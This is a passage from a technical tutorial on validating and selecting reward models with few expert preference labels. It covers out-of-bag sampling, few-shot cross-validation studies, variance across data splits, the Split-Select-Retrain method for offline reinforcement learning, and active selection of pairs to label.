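The fraction 1/e is also what drawing with replacement leaves over. A single draw misses a given comparison with probability 1 − 1/n, so n draws all miss it with probability

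(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

The logarithm of this is n × ln(1 − 1/n), which approaches −1 as n grows, so the probability approaches 1/e, or 36.8%. With 240 pairs it is 36.7%, which leaves about 88 pairs undrawn on average. Statisticians call the undrawn examples "out-of-bag". Christiano and colleagues don't state that their validation sets consisted of the undrawn comparisons. This is an inference from the matching fraction, which would be an odd choice for any other reason.

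Out-of-bag validation requires no extra training if the developer already wants an ensemble. With three predictors, however, only about 75% of the pairs are out-of-bag for at least one predictor and only 5% for all three, which leaves little data for checking the ensemble as a whole. Each predictor also sees only 63% of the distinct labels, which makes the score pessimistic. Drawing individual pairs would cause the same leakage as splitting pairs at random, so the developer should instead draw 40 prompts with replacement, which leaves out about 14 or 15 of them.

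Christiano and colleagues also used the validation loss in an unusual way. They aimed to keep it between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, rather than choosing the penalty that minimised it. A validation loss above this range suggests overfitting and calls for a stronger penalty, while one below it suggests that the model could fit the data more closely.

Such a wide target is reasonable for a small and noisy validation set, and suits a system in which new labels keep arriving during training. However, the ratio measures overfitting, not quality. A predictor with a training loss of 0.53 and a validation loss of 0.69 has an acceptable ratio of 1.3, but does no better on new pairs than giving every response the same score.

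### Does it choose well from a few dozen examples?

The best-known test of cross-validation on language models gave discouraging results. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers who claimed their models learned a task from a few examples had often tuned their methods on much larger validation sets. They tested what happens when the same few examples must also be used for tuning.

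They compared cross-validation with a criterion based on minimum description length, the idea that a good model allows a short encoding of the labels. Like cross-validation, it divides the data into folds, but it scores each fold with a model trained only on the folds before it. In the running example, the model that predicts the second fold is trained on eight prompts, and the one that predicts the fifth is trained on 32. The average training set has only 16 prompts, so the criterion favours candidates that learn quickly.

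The main experiment compared differently worded prompts for retrieving facts, such as a person's place of birth. It covered 41 kinds of fact, with about 12 candidate prompts each, and nine language models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. With five labelled examples, the prompts that either criterion chose were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most models, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt about 56% of the time. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation clearly improved the results.

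In another experiment, closer to training a reward model, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 32 examples for each of eight language tasks. They had to choose one of four stopping points and one of four values of another training setting, and they repeated this with four different sets of examples. The average scores were as follows.

| How they chose among the 16 combinations | Average score |
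|---|---|
| Worst combination | 69.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Average over all combinations | 73.9 |
| Best combination | 77.2 |

Picking a combination at random would have done slightly better than using either criterion. A preliminary analysis suggested that reliably choosing a better-than-average combination would take several thousand examples.

Later in 2021, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *FewNLU*. They fine-tuned a language model on seven similar tasks with 64 labelled examples each, varying settings such as the learning rate, the prompt and the length of training. They tried six ways of splitting the examples, running each four times, and compared them by the test score of the chosen settings and by the rank correlation between validation and test scores across settings.

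| Splitting strategy | Average test score | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random splits | 79.0 | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation with four folds | 78.7 | 0.44 |
| Drawing with replacement, validating on undrawn examples | 77.6 | 0.67 |
| Minimum description length | 77.0 | 0.37 |
| Two independent samples that may overlap | 76.9 | 0.61 |
| Two clusters of similar examples | 75.4 | 0.57 |

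Zheng and colleagues recommend repeated random splits. The method's 0.3-point lead over cross-validation in test score means little, since scores on single tasks typically varied by one to five points between runs. The difference in correlation is more interesting. Four-fold cross-validation trains on 48 examples and validates on 16 in each run, while their random splits used 32 for each. They argue that recognising good settings mattered more than having extra training examples.

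The two studies contradict each other less than it seems. A badly chosen learning rate can ruin a model, and this will show up even in a noisy score. But in the study by Perez and colleagues, most of the combinations to choose from were reasonable, and the best scored less than 8 points above the worst. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differed in their models and number of examples.

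Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, measured how far off the estimates are for individual tasks. They trained image classifiers with five learning algorithms on tasks with five classes and five labelled images per class, drawn from three collections, and compared each estimate with the accuracy on a much larger test set. The average absolute error was

- 5 to 14 points for cross-validation with five folds
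- 7 to 27 points for a single held-out set
- 10 to 53 points for leave-one-out
- 11 to 43 points for drawing with replacement and validating on the undrawn images.

Five-fold cross-validation gave the smallest error for all 15 combinations of algorithm and collection. In the worst leave-one-out result, an algorithm classified 70% of new images correctly but scored 17% in validation. Shimabucoro and colleagues suspect that the class imbalance described above is the cause, and found that the error grew as they increased the number of classes and left fewer examples in each.

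For choosing between the five algorithms, leave-one-out cross-validation and sampling with replacement did slightly better than five-fold cross-validation, but the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy never exceeded about 0.4. The results imply that, on two of the three datasets, always using the algorithm with the highest average accuracy over many tasks would have worked better than using the labels to choose an algorithm for each task. On miniImageNet, that algorithm scored 66.1%, compared with 64.3% for the best method of choosing task by task.

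This suggests a practical alternative for minor settings such as the learning rate. The developer can take a large public preference dataset, repeatedly draw 40 prompts from it, and find the settings that work best on average when tested on the rest. The developer can then use these settings as defaults and need their own 240 pairs only to check that nothing has gone badly wrong. The public data may differ from the conditions of use, but settings seem to carry over between datasets better than accuracies do.

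All three studies are several years old, and none used reward models. Similar tests on current language models seem to be rare. But the difficulty comes mostly from having few labels, and Perez and colleagues found that larger models did not remove it.

### What changes with large reward models

Papers on reward models mostly report a single held-out set. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), for example, describes a reward model trained on 1,130 human-labelled examples with one 90/10 split. Cross-validation would have been practical at this scale, because the model had 0.6 billion parameters and took 20 to 30 minutes to train on one graphics processor. At that speed, comparing five candidates with five folds would take 8 to 13 hours, and the 131 runs for nested cross-validation and the final choice would take about two to three days. That many runs would be much harder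 to justify for a model a hundred times larger.

Cross-validation takes less compute if the developer freezes the language model and trains only a linear scorer on its internal states. In the running example, the developer would run the language model once on each of the 160 responses and store the states. Each fold then takes seconds, so the developer can leave out one prompt at a time or repeat the procedure a hundred times. The stored states must come from a model that hasn't been trained on any of the 240 pairs, or the held-out labels will already have influenced them.

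Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, used cross-validation this way for image classifiers. They used two folds to choose the settings of a linear layer, with as few as two labelled images per class from the new conditions. Accuracy was mostly within 10% of what they got by tuning on a large validation set. That is encouraging for so little data, but even a 5% loss would exceed most of the differences between candidates discussed here. The results also apply only to the linear scorer, so they may help the developer choose a base model but not a learning rate for fine-tuning all of its weights.

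Full fine-tuning runs are probably most useful for learning how long to train. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to their reward model, while training for several epochs quickly led to overfitting. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also reports a drastically higher validation loss after more than one epoch, and *Command A* (2025) describes a catastrophic collapse in the second. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites several projects that got strong results with two or more epochs, and its own experiments covered one, two and three. The right number of epochs evidently depends on the data and the model, and the differences can be large enough to detect with a few dozen prompts.

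To choose the number of training epochs, the developer can record the validation loss after every epoch in all five folds, average the five curves, and pick the epoch at which the average is lowest. The final run on all 240 pairs then trains for that many epochs. This is better than stopping each fold at its own lowest validation loss, which would bias the score and produce five different stopping points.

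The final run has more data than the run in each fold, so its epochs are longer. With batches of eight pairs, an epoch takes 24 steps in each fold and 30 in the final run. If two epochs were best in the folds, the developer could train the final model for the same number of steps, 48, or the same number of epochs, which would take 60 steps. Keeping the number of epochs seems safer, since the overfitting in these reports began when models saw the same labels again. The learning rate schedule also affects the comparison between lengths of training. Ouyang and colleagues lowered the rate gradually to a tenth of its initial value by the end of training. With a schedule like this, a model stopped after the second of three planned epochs has trained at higher rates than one that was meant to stop there. The developer should either do separate runs for each length of training or keep the learning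 rate constant.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a constant learning rate, chosen in pilot runs and kept unchanged throughout the main experiments. The pilot runs, with 75,000 comparisons each, tried two rates a factor of five apart and scored them on 512 comparisons from 64 held-out prompts. The higher rate won every time. A validation set of that size can support little more than a choice between two widely spaced candidates when one wins consistently.

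A developer who is uneasy about using a final model that was never tested on held-out labels can instead keep the five models from cross-validation, put their scores on the same scale, and average them. Each of the five was validated on held-out labels, and together they were trained on every label. The average is usually at least as accurate as a typical one of the five, but scoring a response takes five times as much computation.

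## How much the result depends on which episodes are held out

In the invented cross-validation results above, one candidate's accuracy ranged from 60% to 85% between folds, so two developers with the same labels could choose different reward models by holding out different episodes. Before relying on a choice, a developer should find out how much of it is due to chance and what causes the variation.

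### Four sources of variation

A validation score depends on the quality of the training method, and also on which prompts or episodes the developer collected, which of them they used for training and which for validation, and the random seed. The seed sets the initial values of any new weights and the order of the training examples. To measure how much one of these factors affects the score, the developer repeats the experiment many times, changing only that factor. With 40 prompts, they could start by setting ten aside for validation and training on 20 of the other 30.

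| Source | What changes in each repeat | What stays fixed | Training runs per repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Initial weights and order of examples | Training and validation prompts | 1 |
| Training set | Which 20 of the 30 prompts are for training | Validation prompts and seed | 1 |
| Validation set | Which of the 20 unused prompts are scored | The trained model | 0 |
| Collection | The whole batch of 40 prompts | Seed | 1 |

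The last row is the hardest because the developer has only one batch. They can imitate a new batch by drawing prompts with replacement from the one they have, but this can't produce any kind of prompt that the original batch lacks.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, made such measurements on two image tasks, two language tasks and a task from immunology. They trained each model 200 times for each source of variation. Redrawing the data with replacement, which combines the three data sources in the table, caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights or the order of the examples generally caused less than half as much variance. On the three classification problems they checked, the spread from redrawing the data was close to what the standard error formula predicts from the size of the test set alone. This suggests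 that most of the spread came from the choice of test examples.

Many developers only repeat training with different seeds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why this isn't enough. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52, and both always give the same answers. Repeating the test shows no variation, but a different 100 questions could easily change each score by five.

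Seeds can still matter for reward models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained with five different seeds had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points in their overall score on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The standard deviation was 7.2 points on one part of the benchmark, which the paper associates with subtle differences between responses. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten scoring layers trained on the same preferences scored the same response, their scores had a variance of 3 to 14. Some of this variance may be harmless, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change any preference.

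Fixing the other sources of randomness at a single setting can also give a misleading answer. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) studied text classification with 1,000 labelled examples. In one experiment, a language model learned from a few examples in its prompt. Changing the order of those examples, with everything else fixed at one random setting, gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points, more than the 2.2 points from changing everything at once. Averaged over 20 settings of the other sources, the standard deviation from order was only 0.9 points.

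They then scored each source's importance by taking its average standard deviation, subtracting that of all the other sources together, and dividing the difference by the overall standard deviation. A positive score means the source matters more than all the others combined. For fine-tuned models, the average score was 0.52 for how the data were split into training, validation and test sets, and 0.34 for which 1,000 examples had labels. Order and initial weights had positive average scores only when there were two classes, as there are with preference pairs.

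### When a few episodes matter most

The choice of held-out episodes matters most when the important outcome is rare. Suppose that a robot has recorded 100 episodes and completed its task in five of them. If the developer holds out 20 at random, the probability that none of the five successes is among them is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.32

Suppose 5 of 100 episodes are successes and 20 episodes are held out at random. The validation set contains no successes in 32% of splits, exactly one in 42%, and two or more in 26%. When it contains none, a reward model that misjudges every success could get a perfect validation score. If a success is worth 20 points and a failure nothing, the true average over the 100 episodes is 1 point, but the held-out average is 0 with no successes, 1 with one, and 2 or more with at least two.

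The developer can instead always put one success in the validation set and leave four for training. Both sets then have the same success rate as the whole dataset. But with only one held-out success, the model's accuracy on successes can only be 0% or 100%, so the check is still very weak.

Forcing one success into validation also hides some of the uncertainty. The held-out average is 1 point in every split, so it looks stable, even though five successes in 100 episodes are compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 11%. If the developer forces three successes into validation to get a better check, the held-out average rises to 3 points unless the developer weights each success by 1/3 and each failure by 1.12. Moving three successes into validation also leaves only two in the 80 training episodes, half the original rate.

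### Repeating the random split

In repeated random splitting, the developer trains each candidate on the training part of every split and averages its validation scores. This reduces the influence of any one split, though the number of successes in each validation set can still vary. With five random splits, there would be only a 0.3% chance that none of the validation sets contained a success.

Let V be the variance of the score from one split and ρ the correlation between the scores from two splits. With K splits, the variance of the average is

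V/K + ρV × (K − 1)/K

Only the first term vanishes as K grows. Suppose the developer repeatedly holds out ten of the 40 prompts to evaluate an already trained reward model. Two random sets of ten share 2.5 prompts on average, so the correlation is 0.25. The standard error is 9.4 points with one split, 5.9 with five, 5.0 with 20 and 4.7 with infinitely many. The last figure is the standard error from scoring all 40 prompts once. For a model that is retrained on each split, the correlation also depends on how much its training sets overlap.

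Bouthillier and colleagues used the same formula to show that changing more things between runs makes their average more precise, because it lowers the correlation between them. They searched for good settings once, then averaged up to 100 runs with those settings. When only the initial weights changed, the average was at best as precise as the average of two fully independent runs, each with its own search. Changing the data split made it as precise as 2 to 10 independent runs, and changing everything except the search made it as precise as 2 to 100. A hundred runs of the last kind took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours if the search was repeated each time. A developer should therefore use a new seed with every new split, which takes no extra compute.

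### Split-Select-Retrain

*Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) applies repeated splitting to offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from recorded episodes. The recordings include rewards, so there is no reward model. Each candidate is a learning algorithm with particular settings, and the developer has to choose the one that will produce the best policy.

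Their method, Split-Select-Retrain, has these steps.

1. Divide the episodes at random into two halves, one for training and one for validation. Do this K times.
2. Train every candidate on each training half, and estimate the resulting policy's value on the matching validation half.
3. Average each candidate's K estimates and select the candidate with the highest average.
4. Retrain that candidate on all the episodes and use the resulting policy.

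The second step is harder than checking a reward model, because the recordings show what happened under the old policy and the new one might have acted differently. Estimating a policy's value from another policy's episodes is called off-policy evaluation. One method gives each episode a weight w, the probability that the new policy would take all of the recorded actions divided by the probability that the old policy would. If G is the total reward in an episode, called its return, the estimate is

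estimated value = (sum of w × G) / (sum of w)

If the old policy chose each of two actions in an episode with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose each with probability 0.9, the episode's weight is 0.81/0.25 = 3.24. With only one validation episode, the weight cancels out and every candidate policy gets the same estimate, so this method needs a reasonably large validation set. Fitted Q-evaluation instead uses the validation episodes to train a model that predicts the new policy's future reward.

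### The theorem and its example

Nie and colleagues proved that, for some tasks and datasets, choosing by a single split has a substantial probability of picking a candidate that performs much worse than the best one. In these cases, averaging over splits picks the best candidate with a probability that approaches one as the number of splits grows.

The proof uses a chain of six states. In each of six steps, the policy moves forward or back. It can collect a small reward at the start of the chain or a much larger one at the far end. The old policy moved at random, so each of the 2⁶ = 64 sequences of actions was equally likely, and only one earns the highest return. A dataset of 200 episodes contains that sequence about three times. Each of the six candidates plans a different number of steps ahead, from one to six, and only the six-step candidate can learn to go to the far end.

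To be selected, this candidate needs at least one copy in the training half to learn from and at least one in the validation half to show its value. All three copies land in the same half with probability

2 × (100/200) × (99/199) × (98/198) = 0.246

A single split therefore picks the wrong candidate about a quarter of the time. In the other 75.4% of splits, the best candidate's estimate is more than twice the highest estimate the short-sighted policy could get. The best candidate therefore has the highest average across splits if at least half of them pick it, and the probability of this approaches 1 as the number of splits grows. With five splits, at least three pick the best candidate about 90% of the time.

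Relying on a single split is worse when the split is uneven. If 20% of the episodes were held out in this example, the failure rate would be 52%, and most failures would occur because the validation set contained no copy.

### Results on patients, pupils and robots

The largest experiment used a simulator of patients with sepsis. At each step, the policy can give any combination of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. It gets a reward of 1 if the patient is discharged and −1 if the patient dies. Nie and colleagues recorded episodes under a nearly optimal policy that took a random action 5% of the time. In one version, the policy can't see the patient's glucose level or whether they have diabetes.

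The tutoring data came from a simulator based on a study of about 200 children learning to calculate volumes. In the simulator, the policy chooses between encouragement, a guided prompt and a hint. For each robot task, people controlled robot arms for 200 episodes. In one task, they deliberately threw a can out of the workspace in half of the episodes instead of putting it in the bin. In the other, they used two arms to pass an object from one to the other.

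The table shows the average true return of the selected candidate after retraining on all the episodes.

| Task | 2-fold cross-validation | 5-fold cross-validation | Two repeated splits | Five repeated splits | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, everything visible, 200 patients | −10.26 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis, partly hidden, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
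| Tutoring, 200 pupils | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Robot with a can, 200 episodes | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Two robot arms, 200 episodes | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Five repeated splits did best in every row, by a wide margin on sepsis and the two-armed task and by a very small one on the other two. The sepsis returns must be on a different scale from the rewards, perhaps multiplied by 100.

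Nie and colleagues also tried a single split and a variant that used the lower end of a bootstrap interval for each validation estimate. On sepsis with 1,000 patients, the single split did worst, and the variant also failed to choose good policies. Resampling only the validation half can't correct for an unlucky training half. Another baseline, a tournament between the candidates' predictions of future reward, scored −1.92 on this task, but it beat five repeated splits on one dataset for a simulated running robot, with a return of 4,422 versus 4,290.

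The two sepsis rows use different versions of the task, so comparing them can't show the effect of having more patients. A separate comparison used 200, 1,000 and 5,000 patients in the partly hidden version. With 200, most candidates were poor and repeated splitting was crucial. Its advantage over a single split was smaller with 1,000 patients and smaller still with 5,000, but didn't disappear. The number of candidates also fell, from 540 in the smaller datasets to 148 in the largest, which may have made the choice easier.

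### How strong the argument is

The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. In the chain example, one action sequence in 64 is worth far more than all the others. If the return varies smoothly between episodes, any two halves of the data will be much more alike, and a single split will do less harm.

The theorem also does not favour repeated random splits over cross-validation. In the chain example, five-fold cross-validation would hold out each copy of the best episode once. It would fail only if all three copies were in the same fold, which would happen about 4% of the time.

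Repeated splitting also can't help when the dataset contains too few copies. The proof assumes three because that is about the average, but 4% of datasets with 200 episodes would contain no copy and another 14% only one. A split needs a copy in each half, so every split fails in about 18% of datasets. In those datasets, the scores could agree closely across splits and still favour the wrong candidate.

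The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, but they seem to use one recorded dataset for most tasks, and the table gives no margins of error. The method of off-policy evaluation also made a larger difference than the number of splits; averaging can remove noise from a poor estimate, but not its bias. On sepsis with 1,000 patients and five splits, the return was 6.75 with the weighted estimate described above and about 4.5 with two related methods. With eight versions of fitted Q-evaluation, the return ranged from −75.54 to 2.84.

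### What carries over to preference labels

A developer with preference labels doesn't need off-policy evaluation, because they can compare the held-out labels directly with the reward model's scores. This removes a main reason for the poor results of five-fold cross-validation, which Nie and colleagues blame on unreliable value estimates from small validation folds. Accuracy on 48 preference pairs is noisy too, but it isn't biased by the size of the fold, and averaging over five folds gives the accuracy on all 240 pairs. We therefore don't expect repeated splits to help nearly as much with preferences, although Zheng and colleagues' results suggest they may still rank candidates better.

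If each label compares segments from two different episodes, splitting the episodes in half leaves about 60 of 240 comparisons for training and 60 for validation, because the other 120 have one segment in each half. Repeating the split changes which comparisons are excluded, so nearly all of the labels are eventually used. But each model still trains on only about a quarter of them, and the candidate that performs best with 60 comparisons may not be the best with 240.

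If only five of 100 labelled episodes show a dangerous action, the preferences about them may be the most important labels in the dataset. A random split can easily leave them out of validation, and even when it includes them, they have little effect on average accuracy. The developer should report how many of these labels each validation set contained and how often the reward model predicted them correctly.

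### Retraining on all the labels

Split-Select-Retrain ends by training the final policy on every episode. Nie and colleagues found that most policies did better when trained on all of the data rather than half, particularly when the dataset was small or the task difficult. The same should be true of reward models.

However, retraining leaves no held-out labels to measure the final model, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't accurately estimate the final policy's value. The winner's average validation score is a poor substitute because selection bias raises it, the smaller training sets lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

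A developer who needs an accuracy estimate can set aside a test set before the first split. With eight test prompts, the developer would repeatedly split the other 32 to select a candidate, retrain it on all 32, and measure its accuracy once on the 48 test pairs. At 70% accuracy and with the design effect assumed earlier, the standard error would be about 10 points, so the developer could detect only a serious failure. If the reward model is only one of several safeguards, using the test labels for training may be better.

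The final run's seed could also be unlucky. Training the chosen candidate with three to five seeds and averaging the scores reduces this risk without using more labels.

### Reporting the spread and the winners

An average over splits hides how much the results varied from split to split. The developer should also report the number of splits, the size of the validation set, the range or standard deviation of each candidate's scores, and how often each candidate ranked first. The results of 20 splits, each with ten held-out prompts, might look like this.

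| Candidate | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest | Splits won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scorer on a frozen model | 69% | 56% to 80% | 5 |
| Small model, fully fine-tuned | 71% | 57% to 83% | 12 |
| Large model, fully fine-tuned | 67% | 45% to 85% | 3 |

The small model looks best, but it lost on eight of the 20 splits. The large model sometimes did extremely well and sometimes did worse than chance, so it might be worth testing again if more labels arrive.

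To compare two candidates, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend calculating the share of splits in which one beats the other. They call that candidate better if the confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and reaches 75% or more. In simulations with 50 splits, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and gave about 5% false positives. Comparing single runs missed about 75% and gave about 10% false positives. Requiring the average difference to be as large as a typical published improvement missed about 90%.

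The lead a candidate needs to reach the 75% threshold depends on the size of the validation set. Under the earlier assumptions, a candidate wins 75% of independent comparisons if it is about 6 points better with ten held-out prompts, or about 3 points better with 40. Splits of the same 40 prompts are far from independent, so winning on 15 of 20 splits is much weaker evidence than winning 15 of 20 comparisons on new prompts. For the same reason, dividing the standard deviation over splits by the square root of the number of splits would understate the standard error.

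Developers can also check how few labels the winner depends on. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their influence, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The ranking from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, was notably more robust. The Chatbot Arena result is a worst case, because a random split would rarely remove exactly those votes. To run this check on two reward models, a developer only needs to count the pairs on which they disagree. If one model wins eight of these pairs and the other wins four, removing five of the eight would reverse the result. The developer can read those eight pairs and decide whether the labels are right.

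## Learning the reward from fewer labels, and what that does to validation

A developer with a small budget can also try to learn more from each training label by choosing which pairs the expert labels, adding unlabelled data to the training set, or using a few trusted labels to make better use of a large, noisy dataset. Each approach can improve the reward model but also limits which labels the developer can still use for validation.

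### Choosing the next pair to label

In the running example, the expert labelled every pair of responses to 40 prompts. Responses usually cost much less than labels, so the developer could instead generate responses to thousands of logged prompts and ask the expert only about the most informative pairs. This approach, called active learning, works in a loop.

1. The expert labels a few random pairs, and the developer trains a first reward model on them.
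2. The developer gives every unlabelled pair a score for how much its label would probably improve the model.
3. The expert labels the pair with the highest score, or a batch of high-scoring pairs.
4. The developer updates the model and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score. One common choice is ensemble disagreement. The developer trains several models, usually with different random seeds, and each model predicts which of two responses, A or B, the expert will prefer. The score is the variance of these predictions, with A counted as 1 and B as 0. With five models, a three-to-two split gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and a unanimous prediction gives zero.

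Information gain also takes account of how confident each model is. If p is a model's probability that the expert prefers A, the uncertainty about the label, in bits, is the entropy

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The information gain is the entropy of the models' average probability minus the average of their separate entropies:

information gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which model was right. The difference measures how much the label would help the developer decide between the models. The table compares three pairs.

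| Five models' probabilities that A wins | Disagreement | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

All five models give close to even odds on the first pair, so its label would add almost no information. Labelling the second pair would give strong evidence against two or three of the models, depending on the label. Yet the two pairs have the same disagreement score, and selecting by entropy alone would favour the first.

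A third approach comes from statistical experimental design. Suppose the reward is linear, with weights θ, and let z be the difference between the features of A and B. The Bradley-Terry probability that A wins is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·z)). Each labelled pair adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to a matrix M, which measures how much information the labels give about θ. The variance of the estimated score difference for any pair is roughly zᵀM⁻¹z.

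D-optimal design chooses the pair that most increases the determinant of M, which shrinks the region of plausible values for θ. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z

so this rule selects pairs with a poorly known score difference and an outcome that is hard to predict. G-optimal design instead minimises the largest variance over all pairs in the pool.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that both criteria depend only on the width of the confidence intervals, not on where they lie. Suppose the estimated score difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the developer already knows which response is better. Zhao and Jun's simpler method scores each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the size of the estimated difference.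 This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so the expert labels the second.

They also analyse a pool of d unrelated pairs in which one pair is nearly tied, with a true score difference of ε. To get every pair right, a G-optimal method needs about d/ε² labels, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200. However, the analysis treats a mistake on a near tie as being as serious as any other. It also lets the learner ask about the same pair many times and get a fresh answer each time, whereas a real expert might just repeat their first answer.

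### Does active selection beat random selection?

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tests active selection with a budget close to the ones discussed here, on 12 tasks with recorded behaviour from simulated robots and mazes. Each reward model started with eight labelled pairs and then received 60 more from a pool of 150,000, chosen at random or by information gain. A simulated annotator gave the labels, and about 5 to 15% of them were wrong.

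They compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward model. Their own, PreferenceEKF, updates a probability distribution over 200 combinations of the network's weights after each label. The table shows how much active selection raised the log-likelihood of the test labels, averaged over the course of labelling. Log-likelihood is the negative of the loss, so a positive number means active selection did better.

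| Method | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation around one trained network | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling of the last layer's weights | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped the ensemble, made no clear difference to PreferenceEKF, and made no difference to dropout. When Zhou and Biyik instead selected pairs by disagreement or entropy, the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, did no better than with random pairs.

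With active selection, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Active selection added only about 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, so PreferenceEKF with random pairs must also have beaten the ensemble with actively selected pairs. In this experiment, improving the training method raised the score more than improving the selection of pairs.

The results on real preferences are more favourable. Zhao and Jun trained a linear scorer on a frozen two-billion-parameter language model, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They selected pairs in batches of 50 and averaged over 50 runs. Their method consistently had the highest accuracy. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated score difference, started slowly but nearly caught up.

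On artificial data, though, uncertainty sampling did much worse than random selection. Zhao and Jun built a pool with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones that all tested nearly the same feature. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the hard pairs, so the model learned little about anything else. Real pools may contain similar clusters, such as many near-ties between two versions of the same joke.

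*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies which steps in a set of recorded episodes should get a reward label. Its method, SURE, multiplies the reward model's uncertainty about a step by how likely the policy is to go from there to states that currently look valuable. In an artificial task with 48 states, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return possible with every reward known, while random selection needed 132.

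They also reported the percentage of recorded states that needed a label to reach the same 95% level in two larger tasks.

| Selection rule | Large maze | Simulated running robot |
|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Uncertainty only | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Random | 2.88% | 7.06% |
| States just before valuable ones | 3.28% | 6.64% |

Selecting what to label by uncertainty alone saved almost two-thirds of the labels on the robot and almost none in the maze, where the last rule did worse than chance. The savings from SURE are impressive, but the labels were exact numerical rewards. The maze dataset also has about four million steps, so even 0.15% of them could be around 6,000 labels.

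A developer can't tell beforehand which of these cases theirs will resemble. To find out, they have to compare a model trained on chosen pairs with one trained on random pairs, and the validation set for that comparison can't consist of chosen pairs.

### Why chosen labels make a biased validation set

Active selection deliberately changes the mix of pairs. Suppose 80% of the pairs in use are clear and 20% are close, but 70% of the pairs chosen for labelling are close. Two candidates might perform as follows.

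| | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Accuracy in use | Accuracy on chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 80% | 55% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Candidate 2 | 76% | 62% | 73.2% | 66.2% |

Holding out some of the chosen labels for validation would understate the two accuracies by 12.5 and 7 points and favour the wrong candidate. More labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this, and neither would cross-validation, because every fold would have the same mix.

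The comparison can be unfair even when both candidates are equally good on close pairs. If the developer selected pairs on which an ensemble of small networks disagreed, the validation set is full of cases that are hard for small networks. Different pairs may be hard for a large language model, so the comparison would make it look better than it is.

Importance weights usually can't correct this. If the rule always takes the highest-scoring pair, no other pair can be selected, so the weight q/p is undefined for the rest, as it was for translation prompts in the earlier example. The next section describes corrections for test labels drawn at random with known, unequal probabilities.

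Choosing pairs in response to earlier answers also invalidates Zhao and Jun's confidence bounds for the fitted model. Their more elaborate algorithm therefore ends by collecting new labels for all the pairs it selected in its main rounds and fitting the final model to these labels alone. This preserves the bounds but requires as many new labels as the main rounds used.

### Setting aside a random sample first

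The simplest remedy is to draw the validation set before active selection starts.

1. Draw prompts at random from the logs, separately for each type of case, and generate responses with the current policy.
2. Have the expert label one random pair for each of these prompts.
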